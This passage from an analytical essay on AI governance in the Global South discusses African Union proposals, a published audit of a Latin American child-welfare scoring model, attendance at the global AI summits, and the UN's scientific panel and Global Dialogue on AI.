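- A warning system would detect deepfakes and disinformation, with tests of its accuracy in at least 25 African languages.
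- The African Union would hold an annual forum for at least ten years, which would also negotiate with technology companies on behalf of its members.

Joint negotiation is the most promising idea, because it addresses the weak bargaining position of small countries. The institute would need money and computers, but the paper gives no budget. Segun and colleagues note that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, too few to test frontier models properly.

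The warning system is risky because a government could use it against its critics. It would monitor social media, messages and radio for harmful content and alert the authorities, among others. Segun and colleagues observe that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition, and report that Nigeria's government asked Twitter for the means to delete posts, but they do not explain how they would keep such a government from misusing the system.

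### Systems that nobody audits

Safety institutes that test frontier models will not catch faults in a welfare program, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue are the more urgent problem in most of the Global South. The title of their paper, *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, echoes Eduardo Galeano's *Open Veins of Latin America* (1971), the best-known popular book of the dependency school. Researchers have counted 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Across Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 audits or assessments of deployed AI systems published over ten years. The British government counted 524 firms selling such services in Britain.

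Global South researchers audited a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children every month. The model was supposed to estimate the risk that someone was violating a child's rights. It actually predicted whether the authorities would separate the child from the family, because its designers had found this the easiest outcome to predict. A neglected child whom no official had ever noticed might therefore get a low score.

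The model's reported accuracy of 0.94 was also misleading. It means that, given one randomly chosen child whom the authorities later separated and another whom they did not, the model gives the first a higher score 94% of the time. Caseworkers need to know how often an alert is right. The authorities separated about 3 in every 1,000 children, and the system sent alerts for the 5% with the highest scores, which caught 73% of the cases. Among 100,000 children, there would be 300 separations and 5,000 alerts. The alerts would include 219 of the 300 separated children and miss 81. About 4,780 alerts would be for children whom the authorities would not separate. Some of those families might still need help, but caseworkers could not identify them from the score.

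The designers had left out whether a child was indigenous, yet indigenous children still received higher scores on average. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data contained none. Galdon Clavell and Magaard delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that had commissioned it never published it.

The national AI safety institutes could not have caught any of this. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, they have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff, and they study the dangers of frontier models, such as help with biological weapons. Kenya and Singapore are the only Global South countries among the 11 members of the institutes' international network. Members of the network jointly tested models in ten languages in 2025, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, but a benefits system can be badly designed even if its model answers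 well in Kiswahili.

No one can reasonably expect a few dozen specialists in catastrophic risk to inspect every welfare office. Rich countries leave that work to regulators, courts and private auditors, which many poorer countries lack or cannot afford. Brazil's AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, of which less than 0.5%, or under $22 million, is for oversight. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to make independent, published evaluation a condition of funding. Their organisation, Eticas, conducts such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal. It is still sensible, because a lender can require publication even where no law requires it, and the unpublished child-welfare report shows why publication matters.

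### Attendance at the summits

Since 2023 governments have held four large AI summits. The table is based on the declarations that came out of them.

| Summit | Governments that endorsed the main text | Passage on poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and India | Welcomes policies that help developing countries build AI capacity |
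| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten rich countries and the EU | Calls for cooperation to bridge digital divides |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, but not the United States or Britain | Lists wider access to AI first among its priorities |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Notes a voluntary charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI |

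More countries took part in the AI summits over time, and the summit texts covered development at greater length. The organisers also changed the name from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park to "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi, which was the first of the four summits to take place in a developing country. India used its position as host much as it had used its position as a large emitter at the Paris climate talks in 2015.

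Attending a summit did not always bring influence. At the 2024 Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the network of safety institutes grew out of their agreement. Ministers from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia signed a separate statement. Kenya joined when the network began work that November, but had no safety institute of its own.

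Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. None of the five was among its 16 signatories by July 2025. They may have disliked the result or been slow to sign, but so far the treaty does not bind any of the poorer countries that helped write it.

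Okolo and Raji found a striking lack of leadership by what they call the Global Majority. They share Png's worry that organisations will offer seats without giving up control, and recommend rotating leadership, travel funding, and working groups with the power to make decisions. They also describe these countries' own initiatives. Latin American governments agreed on an ethics declaration in Santiago in 2023, and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN published a guide for companies and governments in 2024. In April 2025 more than 2,000 delegates met in Kigali, where 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI. According to Segun and colleagues, the declaration said little about safety, which fits Abungu and colleagues' prediction that governments would see AI mainly as a tool for development.

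Funding has grown more slowly than the summits' guest lists. At Bletchley, Britain announced an £80 million programme with Canada, the Gates Foundation and others to support AI for development, starting in Africa. The Paris summit launched Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest, with $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The Kigali declaration proposed a $60 billion fund for Africa, which would come to about $40 per person if fully financed. Okolo and Raji suggest that developing countries issue bonds to finance AI research, but do not explain what income would repay the bonds.

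So far the largest firm commitments have come from Southern governments. India approved about $1.25 billion for its national AI programme, which rents chips to local researchers and start-ups at a subsidised price. Sastry and colleagues had proposed something similar for the whole Global South, among other measures. But India is paying for its own programme and the benefits stay there, and a country as poor as Malawi cannot afford a similar one.

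### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly, where every country has a vote, created two bodies for AI. A scientific panel of 40 experts reviews the evidence, and a Global Dialogue lets governments discuss policy. Developing countries negotiated as a bloc. One of their negotiators, Tony Oweke, later argued in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the panel will need both scientific independence and the trust of governments.

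The UN's scientific panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science cannot yet guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and reports Ressa's view that the forces driving AI are not those that will deliver its benefits. The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026) reports the panel's warning that AI might worsen global inequality because investment and use are growing unevenly. *AI Explained* (2026), by the UN's news service and published on allAfrica, stresses the need for stronger safeguards and the possible benefits for health care and development.

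A single official review covers both catastrophic risk and inequality between countries, which Dafoe's agenda had treated at very different lengths. Poorer countries' votes helped bring this about. The panel can only describe the evidence, and governments are free to ignore it.

The UN scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva a week later. In a submission to it, a coalition called the Global South Alliance complained that a few countries and companies in the North still set the agenda, while the South supplies data, labour, energy and raw materials. CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process* lists the coalition's requests, including money for groups that could not otherwise attend, translation, and openness about how the organisers choose participants. The coalition also wanted governments to agree on uses of AI they would never permit,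 and to discuss moratoria on systems with unacceptable risks. Abungu and colleagues had feared that poorer countries would press for looser rules. These campaigners asked for stricter ones, though their governments may not agree.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build skills, data and computing power. Contributions would be voluntary, and the United States, which has the most AI companies, is unlikely to take the lead. White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. That same month, the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.
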